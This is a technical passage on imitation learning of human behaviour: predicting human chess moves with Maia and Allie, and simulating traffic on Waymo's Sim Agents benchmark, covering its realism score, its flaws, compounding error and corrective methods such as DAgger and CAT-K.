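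No model could reach 100% accuracy, because people don't all play the same move in a given position. The highest accuracy possible on real games is unknown, so nobody can say how much of the missing 43% a better model could predict.

Monroe and colleagues suggest that what limits a network's accuracy in predicting human moves depends on the players' strength. Weaker players choose moves for fairly simple reasons but are inconsistent, and accuracy for them seems to level off at around 50% however good the network is. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn. Enlarging the network improved accuracy several times more for strong players than for weak ones, which fits this explanation.

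The supply of games also limits accuracy. Doubling the size of Allie's network raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points, while halving the number of training games lowered it by 1.0. Zhang and colleagues had already used a full year of blitz games from Lichess.

When the models' top prediction is wrong, the move played is usually ranked close behind. It was among Otter's five most probable moves 91% of the time. Kumar S says that Otter underpredicts blunders because its training method gives rare events little weight. That explanation is doubtful, because log loss is lowest when rare moves get their true probabilities. If 5% of players would blunder away a rook in some position, an ideal model gives that blunder a probability of 5%, so the blunder will almost never be its most probable move. Counting how often a model's top move is a blunder will therefore make even a perfect model appear to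 underpredict blunders.

### Models of individual players

Each personal version of Maia came from further training on one player's games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) puts the minimum needed at 5,000 games, which rules out most people.

Later methods need far fewer games because they fit only a short list of numbers to each player's games instead of retraining the whole network. These numbers describe how the player's choices differ from the norm. *Learning to Imitate with Less* starts with players who have long records and matches a new player to the most similar of them. Carlson (2026) writes in *Matilda* that about 20 games are then enough to make useful predictions.

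Carlson's own method adds 32 numbers per player to a model based on Maia-3, and it begins to help after about 60 of a player's moves, or roughly two games. Among players rated 1000 to 2500, it reduced log loss by only 1.1% on average, with the largest gains for the weakest players. Carlson suggests that weaker players have more room to differ because they choose from a wider range of moves that seem reasonable to them. Thirty-two numbers can't hold as much information as a retrained network, and Maia-3 already receives the player's rating and recent moves, which may leave less for a description of the individual to add.

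### Sampling a move or playing the most probable one

A trained policy gives each move a probability, and the developer decides how the program chooses among them. The program can *sample*, playing a move with a 30% probability 30% of the time, or always play the most probable move. A setting called *temperature* allows choices between these two. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier moves, and near zero the policy almost always plays its top move.

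Only sampling at a temperature of 1 is meant to reproduce the human distribution of moves. Always playing the most likely move is like having a group of people vote on every move, and it usually produces a stronger player than the people in the data. Suppose 40% of players find the one good move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among four mistakes. A policy that samples will go wrong 60% of the time, as people do, but one that plays its most likely move will always choose the good one, because each mistake has a probability of only 15%.

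Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, note that the weakest Maia networks, when run at low temperature, seem to beat the players they imitate, and attribute this to individual mistakes averaging out. A developer who wants an opponent that plays like an 1100-rated person should therefore sample from the network's move probabilities, even though always choosing its top move matches human moves more often.

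Voting doesn't help when most people make the same mistake. If a natural-looking recapture throws away a win and 55% of players choose it, the top-move policy will choose it every time. This is a bigger problem at higher levels, where players distinguish themselves by calculating that a natural move fails. Jacob and colleagues found that the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was clearly weaker than those players even at low temperature, except in the fastest games, where people have little time to calculate.

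### Search that stays close to human play

In the first attempt to remedy this by letting the model look ahead, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to Maia, and its prediction accuracy fell by five to ten percentage points.

Jacob and colleagues got better results from the same networks by controlling how far the search could depart from human play. They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which combines the policy with an estimate of who will win from a given position. The program explores one line of play at a time, and at each step it follows the move a with the highest value of

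Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result the search has found so far after move a, τ(a) is the probability the human policy gives that move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries across all moves. The second term favours moves that people are likely to play, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates who will win from there, and the search updates the averages. At the end, the program chooses each move with a probability proportional to its number of tries.

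This procedure approximately maximises the expected result of the game minus a penalty for the KL divergence from the human policy, hence the name KL-regularised search. The objective resembles that of RLHF, with the human policy as the reference model, but the reward is the expected result. The network learned to estimate that result from who won the recorded games, so no judge had to compare moves. A large c keeps the program close to the human policy, and a small c lets it play whatever seems most likely to win.

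Jacob and colleagues let the search explore 50 lines per move and measured how often its top choice was the move that people had played:

| Rating of players and of network | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

The gain grows with the players' strength, and stronger players are best predicted with a smaller c. Both results make sense if stronger players calculate more and care about smaller advantages. The last column suggests that the original Maia's search may have done badly because it wasn't tied closely enough to human play.

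Search also made the networks much stronger. With some settings, the version that searched won more than 90% of its games against the version that didn't, and it predicted people's moves more accurately.

### Allie's games against people

People recapture a piece at once but spend half a minute on a difficult decision. Allie therefore predicts how long a person would think, and Zhang and colleagues use the prediction to set the amount of search. A position predicted to take a person ten seconds gets ten times as much search as one predicted to take a second, and the average is 50 lines per move. The predictions correlate fairly well with the time people took, at about 0.70.

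Zhang and colleagues then put several versions of Allie on Lichess, along with the original Maia networks, and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. Maia and the versions in the table below were set to play at their opponent's level, so a perfect imitator would have scored 50% against everyone. The researchers grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and calculated the rating implied by each model's results against each band. The skill error is the difference between that rating and the band's average rating.

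| System | Mean skill error | Largest skill error | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, same search for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, search set by predicted thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Sampling moves from Allie's policy, without search, was enough against weak players. It performed at 1134 against 1100-rated opponents, and search made it slightly too strong for them. Against 2500-rated players, who are about as strong as grandmasters, the same policy performed at only 2136, which means scoring about one point in nine. A version that always played the top move and was set to play at 2500 in every game performed at 2260. Allie reached 2528 when the amount of search was set by predicted thinking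 time, but only 2318 with a fixed amount of search and the same average effort, so where the model searched mattered as well as how much.

In a survey, 28.9% of players strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia. The players knew they were facing a bot, which may have changed how they played and almost certainly affected what they said afterwards, so the survey did not test whether Allie could pass for a person. Several players complained of blunders late in the game, although Allie predicted human moves most accurately there. These findings are compatible because many late moves are easy to predict, but a single blunder can decide the game.

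### Copying moves without copying calculation

The test on Lichess showed a weakness that move-matching accuracy almost completely misses. Search raised Allie's accuracy on the standard test by 0.2 percentage points, with the gains coming at ratings of 2300 and above, but it raised Allie's performance against 2500-rated players by nearly 400 rating points. A policy can choose the same move as grandmasters most of the time and still lose to them, because the moves on which they differ include the few that decide the game.

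Game records show the moves a grandmaster played but not the lines they considered and rejected. A network can learn from a million of these moves what a grandmaster's move usually looks like. When the usual-looking move fails for a reason specific to the position, a grandmaster will often notice by working through the consequences. A network that produces its answer in a single pass often misses the problem because it has to recognise it at once.

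Carlson tested this explanation more directly by giving a model Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities. The model learned from human games how much weight to give the evaluations. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. To check that this wasn't just the effect of more training, Carlson trained two models of the same design on the same subset of the data, one with the evaluations and one without. For players rated above 3000, log loss was about 10% lower than Maia-3's with the evaluations and about 0.5% lower without them. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's most probable move failed tactically and the player avoided it.

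In the board game Go, Carlson found that search evaluations improved predictions of professional players by about 2% but made almost no difference for strong amateurs. The improvement for professionals was about as large for games from 2014 and 2015, before strong Go programs existed, as for games from 2025. This suggests that top players, who study with engines, have not simply memorised the moves that engines recommend.

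A network may be able to learn to calculate from examples. Monroe and colleagues trained a larger network of the same design on games that Leela played against itself, and it solved 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles without search. Maia-3 also predicts very strong players' moves up to five percentage points better than earlier models without search. A larger network trained on more games by strong human players might therefore need less help from search.

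But such games are scarce, and many of those on record weren't played by humans. Carlson found that 76% to 98% of the moves in the collections of games by players rated above 3000 came from accounts that belonged to engines or had been flagged for breaking the site's rules. Removing these accounts left only 105 players in that group for the test.

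## Simulated drivers and how their realism is scored

Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians all move at once, unlike chess players, who take turns, and each of them changes the situation the others face. A simulated driver therefore has to do more than copy a recorded driver's path. It has to respond as a person would when the traffic around it departs from the recording.

### Why replayed recordings fail as test traffic

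Replay can also hide faults. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the gap opens at the same moment in every replay, even if the new software hesitates so long that a real driver would have closed it. Montali and colleagues call the difference between what the car did on the road and what it does in simulation "pose divergence". The more the new software differs from the old, the less sense the replayed traffic makes.

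### The Sim Agents task

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, launched the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge in 2023 to encourage better simulated traffic. For each test scene, entrants receive a map and about one second of recorded movement, measured ten times a second. Waymo keeps the rest of the recording secret. Entrants must simulate the next eight seconds for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian present at the end of that first second, up to 128 per scene. They produce 32 of these simulations, called *rollouts*, for each scene. In a rollout, the simulated road users' actions affect what happens to them next. The dataset has about 487,000 scenes for training and 45,000 for testing.

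The rules require *closed-loop* simulation, in which the program repeatedly receives the updated scene, including the results of its own earlier choices. Planning all eight seconds from the recorded history would be *open loop*. One program must control the automated car and a separate one must control everyone else, so that a developer could later swap in new driving software.

Waymo can't fully enforce these rules, because entrants upload finished trajectories rather than their programs. Montali and colleagues checked the 2023 entries by reading each team's report, and found several that worked partly or wholly in open loop.

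A bigger limitation is that entrants control the automated car as well as the traffic around it. The challenge therefore never tests how simulated drivers respond to unfamiliar software, which is what developers need them for. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) reports such a test on nuPlan, another collection of recordings. When the paper's simulator controlled every car, the collision rate was 8.1%. When an outside rule-based program drove one car, the rate of collisions with that car was 10.5%, compared with 34.5% for a rival simulator, Nexus.

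### Predicting motion half a second at a time

A language model chooses each piece of text, or *token*, from a fixed vocabulary. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to traffic, and several of the leading entries build on its model.

They first built a vocabulary of movements by cutting the recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and using a clustering algorithm to select 1,024 representative pieces, or tokens, for vehicles. Cyclists and pedestrians had separate vocabularies. One token might represent moving forward four metres while turning slightly left.

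To convert a recorded trajectory into tokens, the program picks the token that ends closest to where the car was half a second later. The match is rarely exact, so the program chooses each token starting from where the last one ended, which stops small errors from adding up. During training, it sometimes picks a slightly worse token, which puts the car a little off its recorded path. It then picks the token that best brings the car back, so the training data includes small deviations and their corrections.

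The network also receives the road map, cut into segments of up to five metres. For each road user, it uses attention, which Maia-3 applies to the squares of a chessboard, to take account of that road user's earlier movements, the nearby road and other road users within 50 metres. It then gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training minimises the log loss of the recorded token, so this is behaviour cloning with half-second movements in place of chess moves.

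To simulate traffic, the program samples one token for every road user and moves them all at once. The new positions become part of the history, the network calculates new probabilities, and the program samples again. Sixteen of these steps simulate eight seconds. Repeating the process from the same starting point gives different rollouts because the sampling is random.

Within a step, each road user chooses independently of the others. Two cars that reach a narrow gap together may both enter it, and neither can respond until the next step. *BehaviorGPT* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2024), whose model won the 2024 challenge, also assumes that road users plan independently over short periods. That seems reasonable for half a second, because drivers seldom react to each other faster than that.

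Shorter steps would allow quicker reactions but make training less useful. Speed and direction barely change in a tenth of a second, so, as Zhou and colleagues point out, a network that predicts ten times a second can achieve a low loss by repeating the last movement. Training then does little to teach it why people brake or turn.

At each step, SMART samples from only the five most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. Wu and colleagues explain that wider sampling gives more variety but lets errors build up into unrealistic motion. With this limit, however, a sudden swerve that ranks tenth among the possible movements can never happen, even when the network has estimated its probability correctly.

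### From rollouts to a realism score

As Waymo's *Sim Agents* page points out, each recording shows only one possible future, so nobody can compare the distributions of simulated and real traffic directly in a single scene. The evaluator instead estimates the probability the simulator gave the recorded future and averages the result over many scenes, much as log loss does for chess moves.

Thirty-two rollouts are far too few to estimate the probability of an exact eight-second path, let alone the paths of everyone in the scene. The evaluator therefore reduces each path to a few features, such as speed and distance to the nearest object, and scores each feature separately.

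For example, take a car's speed, and suppose the evaluator sorts speeds into three bins. Thirty-two rollouts of 80 steps give 2,560 simulated speeds. If half are below 5 metres per second, 30% are between 5 and 10, and 20% are between 10 and 15, the bins have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Now suppose the recorded car spent 60 of its 80 steps in the slowest bin and 20 in the middle one. The evaluator averages the logarithms of the matching probabilities:

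0.75 × ln 0.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.3 ≈ −0.82

It then converts this average back into a probability, e^−0.82 ≈ 0.44, which is the simulator's score for this car's speed.

Even a perfect copy of the recording wouldn't score 1, because the evaluator pools all the moments in a rollout and ignores their order. The copy would give the bins probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, and the same calculation would produce 0.57. Montali and colleagues chose to pool the moments so that a simulated driver could brake a little earlier or later than the recorded one without losing credit.

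Collisions and departures from the road are yes-or-no features, with one answer per rollout. If the simulated car collides in 8 of the 32 rollouts and the recorded car didn't, the score is about 24/32, or 0.75. If the recorded car did collide and the simulated car never does, the score is close to zero, but not exactly zero because the evaluator adds a small amount to each bin.

The *realism score* is a weighted average of the feature scores over all the test scenes. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, list the weights in the 2025 version and the results for a 7-million-parameter SMART model:

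| Feature | Weight | SMART's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.05 | 0.3719 | 0.0186 |
| Acceleration | 0.05 | 0.3984 | 0.0199 |
| Turning speed | 0.05 | 0.5156 | 0.0258 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.05 | 0.6557 | 0.0328 |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.10 | 0.3877 | 0.0388 |
| Time to collision at current speed | 0.10 | 0.8290 | 0.0829 |
| Collision | 0.25 | 0.9693 | 0.2423 |
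| Distance to road edge | 0.05 | 0.6757 | 0.0338 |
| Leaving the road | 0.25 | 0.9501 | 0.2375 |
| Running a red light | 0.05 | 0.9809 | 0.0490 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.7814 |

Collisions and departures from the road together carry half the weight in the realism score and account for 61% of SMART's total. The organisers set the weights by hand, and in 2023 they gave these two features twice the weight of each of the others to promote safety. The gap has since grown.

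The score rewards variety. Montali and colleagues found that one forecasting model scored 11% higher when its 32 rollouts differed than when all 32 were identical. A simulator that always shows the most likely future therefore does worse than one that varies its predictions. In chess, by contrast, move-matching accuracy depends only on the top move.

Researchers train the model on one set of recordings and score it against another. No human judges are involved in the scoring, although some researchers have used human ratings to train simulated traffic.

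### The current standings

Scores from different years aren't comparable, because Waymo has changed how it calculates them. SMART scored 0.6587 on the 2023 version and 0.7591 on the 2024 version, and a reproduction of it scored 0.7814 on the 2025 version. In 2023, a program that copied the secret recordings scored 0.722, so comparing SMART's 2024 score with that figure would make SMART look more realistic than real traffic.

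Published comparisons sometimes mix results from different years. *RLFTSim* (2026) applies the 2025 weights to older results and assumes that the older models would have scored perfectly on obeying traffic lights. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists two models' 2024 scores in the same table as 2025 scores.

Waymo's *Challenges* page confirms that the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboard open. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues give these results, all on the 2025 version:

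| Model | Realism score | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | Imitation |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | Imitation |
| SMART with closed-loop fine-tuning | 0.7846 | Imitation |
| SMART | 0.7814 | Imitation |

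The top five models score within 0.0013 of each other. Closed-loop fine-tuning, which trains a model on situations its own actions produced, accounts for more than half the gap between SMART and the leader. AutoWorld also learns from the recording car's laser scans, which contain details of the surroundings that simplified maps and boxes leave out.

Pei and colleagues trained SMART-R1 by reinforcement learning, with the realism score as the reward and a KL penalty for departing from the imitation model. RLFTSim also trains on a reward based on the score. Because both models were trained to raise the score used to rank them, a lead of a few ten-thousandths is weak evidence that their traffic is more realistic.

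### What a higher score can miss

Cornelisse estimated the range of possible scores using recordings without collisions or departures from the road. Replaying the recordings 32 times scored 0.820, and a policy that acted at random scored 0.454, so the useful part of the scale is much narrower than zero to one. If the range on the leaderboard is similar, the gap between SMART and AutoWorld is about 1.4% of that range.

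Cornelisse then added artificial collisions to the replayed recordings. One collision in every rollout cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, a drop equal to the collision feature's full weight of 0.25. Putting many collisions into a single rollout hardly changed the score, because the evaluator only checks whether each rollout contains a collision, not how many there are or how severe they are.

Because a speed histogram ignores the order of events, a car that waits for four seconds and then drives off can have the same histogram as one that drives for four seconds and then stops. Montali and colleagues wanted to allow small differences in timing, but this method also allows large ones, although other features, such as distance to the nearest object, may reveal some of them.

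Eight seconds may also be too short to reveal a simulator's faults. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) extended the simulations to 60 seconds. Small errors accumulated in the learned simulators, and their cars increasingly left the road, collided or used the wrong lanes. SUMO, which uses hand-written rules and has fewer than 100 adjustable settings, remained more stable. Over eight seconds, however, the best learned models are more realistic than SUMO.

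### Collisions that never happened

The most serious problem is in the recordings. In a random sample of 5,000 training scenes, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, so people who drove like this would crash about once every three and a half minutes. Cornelisse attributes both the collisions and the road departures to labelling errors.

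Lu and colleagues found a similar rate of departures from the road, about 17%. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) gives one likely source of false collisions. The boxes that mark stationary vehicles can be inaccurate or overlap from the start, so two parked cars can be counted as a crash.

To measure this effect, Cornelisse scored a hypothetical driver that followed every recorded path exactly but never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. When a recording contained a false collision, none of the driver's rollouts contained one, so it received almost no credit for the collision feature.

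The ranking is only a rough guide, because Cornelisse used training scenes and the leaderboard uses test scenes. But the leading models' results support the concern. If 16% of the test trajectories also leave the road, a simulator that never left the road should score at most about 0.84 on that feature. SMART scores 0.95, so it is probably reproducing many of the departures, and in the right scenes. It could do this if the first second of a recording often shows a car already outside the mapped road, or two boxes already overlapping.

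The score rewards copying unpredictable mistakes much less. Suppose a scene has one scored car, and drivers in similar situations unpredictably run off the road 5% of the time. A simulator whose car also does so in 5% of rollouts scores 0.95 when the recorded driver stays on the road and 0.05 when they don't, for an average of about 0.905. A simulator whose car never leaves the road averages about 0.95. The less accurate simulator scores higher because the evaluator averages probabilities across scenes, whereas log loss would average their logarithms. Scoring several cars together could weaken this effect.

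This fault also makes agreement a poor measure in chess, and it works against the benchmark's purpose. A model may score worse for reproducing the rare lapses of attention that an automated car needs to cope with, even though it can score better for reproducing false collisions that are visible from the start.

### Whether simulated drivers should make mistakes

Cornelisse argues that a benchmark should separate safety from human-likeness by counting collisions and driving off the road as failures in ordinary driving and measuring realism in other ways. That makes sense for software that will drive a real car, which is Cornelisse's main concern, because passengers want a car that other drivers can predict but don't want it to crash as often as people do.

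Montali and colleagues instead aimed to match the full range of human behaviour, because the simulated drivers exist to test other software. Several teams in 2023 built simulators that searched for futures with few collisions or discarded futures that had collisions. Montali and colleagues say this agrees with human preferences but leaves out some rare behaviour. Real roads have distracted drivers, and a badly designed automated car should sometimes crash into them in simulation. Discarding collisions afterwards can also remove those the automated car caused, which makes it look safer than it is.

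A judge asked to pick the better driving from two clips would nearly always reject a clip that showed a collision. If developers trained simulated traffic on those choices, they would never learn how their driving software handles a driver who is looking at a phone.

A simulated driver can score higher on realism than another and still be less safe. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART with policies trained mainly by self-play, in which copies of a policy learn by driving among one another. SMART had a higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but it also had a higher collision rate. These results can't show whether SMART's extra collisions resembled those of real drivers.

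Cornelisse acknowledges the benchmark's stated aim but argues that simulated drivers are also engineering tools, so developers need to control them and diagnose their faults. Lu and colleagues' simulator scored only 0.7145 on the 2025 version of the benchmark, but it lets developers adjust how fast or cautiously each driver behaves. An engineer testing how a car responds to an impatient driver could find that control more useful than a slightly higher realism score.

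The benchmark's aim is sound for test traffic, but the recordings can't yet support it for collisions. Waymo's data contain many false collisions and, as Montali and colleagues admit, few real ones. They suggest searching driving records for more crashes and near misses, or creating difficult starting situations artificially. Artificial situations would give simulated drivers more chances to make mistakes, but measuring how often people make those mistakes requires records of real driving.

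## Correcting imitators that drift when they act on their own

Behaviour cloning trains a policy on situations that people reached, but in use the policy faces situations that result from its own actions. If a simulated car steers slightly too far to the right, it ends up closer to the kerb than recorded drivers usually are. The network has trained on fewer examples of that situation, so its next prediction is likely to be worse and can take the car somewhere with no examples. Researchers call this *compounding error*. Open-loop tests can't reveal it, because every prediction in them starts from a recorded situation.

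### How fast errors can grow

Suppose a policy is cloned from drivers on a two-lane road with a left turn ahead, all of whom are already in the left lane and stay there. The policy makes a decision every half second, and 1% of the time it wrongly moves to the right lane. It has no examples from the right lane, so it might behave there as it does in the left and stay put 99% of the time, whereas a person would move back at once.

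If each slip cost a single step, the car would spend an average of 0.16 steps in the wrong lane during an eight-second simulation of 16 steps. But the car stays in the wrong lane until another slip happens to bring it back. Over T steps with an error rate of ε, the expected number of steps in the wrong lane is

T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε)

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes this formula from earlier work on predicting sequences.

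| Length of simulation | Steps | Expected steps in the wrong lane | If each slip cost one step | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 16 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 2.6 |
| 16 seconds | 32 | 4.3 | 0.32 | 10.2 |
| 60 seconds | 120 | 37.7 | 1.2 | 144 |

Doubling the simulation from 8 to 16 seconds makes the time in the wrong lane about 3.5 times as long.

The last column shows the classical bound. If a step can cost at most 1, a policy that disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of recorded situations has a total cost at most T²ε higher than the demonstrator's. This is because the policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, and a mistake can spoil at most T steps. Some tasks do show this quadratic growth, as Ross and colleagues point out, but it is a worst case. For the one-minute simulation, the bound is 144 steps, more than the simulation contains.

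### When the bound is too pessimistic

The classical bound takes the error rate per step as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead ask how many recordings are needed to train a policy. Their answer depends on the fact that log loss, added up over a recording, equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the whole sequence of recorded actions. The policy in the example gives a 16-step recording a probability of 85% (0.99 to the power 16) and a 120-step recording a probability of 30%, so training on longer recordings penalises the same slip rate more heavily.

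Foster and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed to match the demonstrator's whole trajectories to a given accuracy need not grow with the length of the trajectories. The proof assumes that one network handles every step and that some setting of that network matches the demonstrator exactly. Under these assumptions, if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the gap between the imitator's performance and the demonstrator's grows at most in proportion to the length of the task, not its square.

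People don't always act the same way in the same situation. When a demonstrator's actions vary, the number of recordings needed can still grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if the imitator can consult the demonstrator during training.

The condition that the network can match the demonstrator exactly is probably the bigger problem for traffic. A simulated driver sees boxes and a simplified map, while a real driver sees brake lights and where a pedestrian is looking. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors compound again when no setting of the network matches the demonstrator. Any training method that sums a separate loss for each step can then do worse than the best available policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

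Experiments also suggest that an inadequate model causes more of the drift than a shortage of recordings does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that the errors of cloned policies depended strongly on task length when the policy could see only part of the situation. Foster and colleagues had found little such dependence in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the network could represent the demonstrator's policy.

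Steering and speed also vary continuously, which can make errors grow much faster. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that the errors of a smooth policy without randomness can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when small disturbances would die away by themselves. With discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, errors grow at most polynomially.

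SMART and its relatives choose from a fixed vocabulary, so the exponential result doesn't apply to them directly. But rounding each movement to the nearest token adds its own error. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially if small disturbances die away and the policy's choices change smoothly with the situation. They also warn that a vocabulary learned from data can reproduce the recordings closely and still cause large errors in use, while evenly spaced bins are safer. This warning may apply to SMART, whose vocabulary comes from data.

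Half-second tokens may reduce drift in another way, by committing the car to half a second of movement at once. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that committing to several actions at a time can slow the growth of errors that might otherwise double with every step. A policy that acts one step at a time but bases each action on older observations gets the same benefit. In traffic, as *RLFTSim* acknowledges, the drawback may be slower reactions.

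### Asking people what they would do

An obvious remedy is to collect demonstrations in the situations the policy reaches when it acts on its own. Ross and colleagues call their version *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation. It starts by training a policy to imitate ordinary demonstrations. The policy then acts on its own, and a demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats.

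In the lane example, people shown the car in the right lane would steer it back. If the policy learned to do this with the same 1% error rate, it would spend 1% of its time in the wrong lane, or 0.16 steps in eight seconds and 1.2 steps in a minute, compared with 1.2 and 37.7 before.

The general guarantee replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover quickly, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task, but if a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than the classical one.

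Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game, with a person supplying the steering labels for one kart. Traffic scenes would need far more labels. A single eight-second rollout with a hundred road users and 16 steps needs 1,600, and training uses hundreds of thousands of scenes. Each new version of the policy would also reach new situations that need new labels.

The answers might not be very good demonstrations either. Someone looking at a diagram of a car halfway onto the pavement can say what its driver ought to do, but that may differ from what drivers really do there. Estimating the distribution of human behaviour would also require asking many people about each situation. A hundred separate answers might not fit together into a plausible scene, because road users react to one another.

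### CAT-K

Another approach is to work out a correction from the recording, without asking a person. If a simulated car has strayed, the program can find the movement that would bring it closest to where the recorded car was half a second later, and train the policy to choose that movement.

This works only while the simulated car does roughly what the recorded car did. Suppose the recorded driver turned left at a junction but the policy drives straight on, which is equally plausible. The computed correction would be to swerve across the junction towards the recorded path. No sensible driver would do that, and a policy trained on such corrections gets worse.

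Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, avoid the problem by steering the rollout. Their method is CAT-K, for "closest among top K", and it starts from a model that has already learned by ordinary cloning:

1. At each step, the program lists the K tokens that the policy considers most probable for a road user.
2. It moves the road user according to whichever of these ends closest to the recorded position at that moment.
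3. From the resulting situation, it searches the whole vocabulary for the token that ends closest to the next recorded position, and this becomes the training target.
4. After the rollout, it adjusts the network to reduce the log loss of the targets.

At the junction, the policy might give the highest probability to going straight and the third highest to a wide left turn. With K set to 5, the rollout takes the wide left turn. This puts the car slightly off the recorded path, an error the policy could easily have made, and the policy learns from the target how to return.

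K sets the balance between following the policy's preferences and staying close to the recording. When K is 1, the rollout always follows the policy's top choice, even if that takes it far from the recording. When K covers the whole vocabulary, the rollout follows the recording as closely as the tokens allow, which amounts to ordinary cloning. Zhang and colleagues tested several values by training the same model for five more passes through the data. Before this extra training, the model scored 0.7581 on 880 validation scenes, using the 2024 version of the realism score.

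| Situations used for the extra training | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Recorded situations (ordinary cloning) | 0.7590 |
| Recorded paths with random disturbances, as in SMART | 0.7556 |
| Rollouts sampled from the five most probable tokens | 0.6478 |
| CAT-K, K = 5 | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K, K = 16 | 0.7604 |
| CAT-K, K = 32 | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K, K = 64 | 0.7602 |

As the third row shows, letting the policy act freely and then correcting it towards the recording was far worse than leaving it alone. Random disturbances didn't help either, perhaps because they differ from the policy's own errors.

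On the 2024 leaderboard, CAT-K raised a 7-million-parameter SMART model from 0.7591 to 0.7702, ahead of a 102-million-parameter version at 0.7614. Part of this improvement came from better tuning rather than from correcting drift. Zhang and colleagues raised the small model to 0.7671 by tuning ordinary cloning more carefully. That leaves a gain of 0.0031 for CAT-K, which is still more than the 0.0023 gained by making the network 14 times larger.

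CAT-K's targets apply in situations that no recorded person was in, so they aren't strictly demonstrations. The method assumes that a driver slightly off their usual path would soon return to it. This is reasonable for small deviations, but the proof that log loss picks out the human distribution no longer applies to the training.

### Using the realism score as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for the whole rollout, not a target for every step, but a reward for driving like a person is hard to find. *RLFTSim* uses the realism score as its reward.

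Because the score belongs to a whole set of rollouts, it doesn't show which of them deserve the credit. RLFTSim therefore recalculates it with each rollout left out in turn. If S(−i) is the score without rollout i, the reward for that rollout is

(average of S(−j) over all the rollouts j) − S(−i)

Suppose the recorded car turned left, and the policy produces four rollouts, one that turns left and three that go straight. The score is 0.74 without the left turn and 0.78 without any one of the three others, so the four scores average 0.77. Each rollout's reward is this average minus the score without that rollout. The left turn gets 0.03 and the others get −0.01 each, so training makes the left turn more likely.

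If all four rollouts had turned left, removing any one of them would hardly have changed the score, and all the rewards would have been close to zero. The reward for a left turn therefore depends on how often the policy already turns left, so unlike a fixed reward, it can favour a mixture of behaviours. In other scenes, where the recorded driver went straight, the reward favours going straight.

RLFTSim adjusts the strength of the KL penalty during training to keep the policy's divergence from the imitation model near 0.01. Its training objective differs slightly from the benchmark's scoring. It trains with four rollouts at a time and therefore improves the expected score of sets of three, while the benchmark scores sets of 32.

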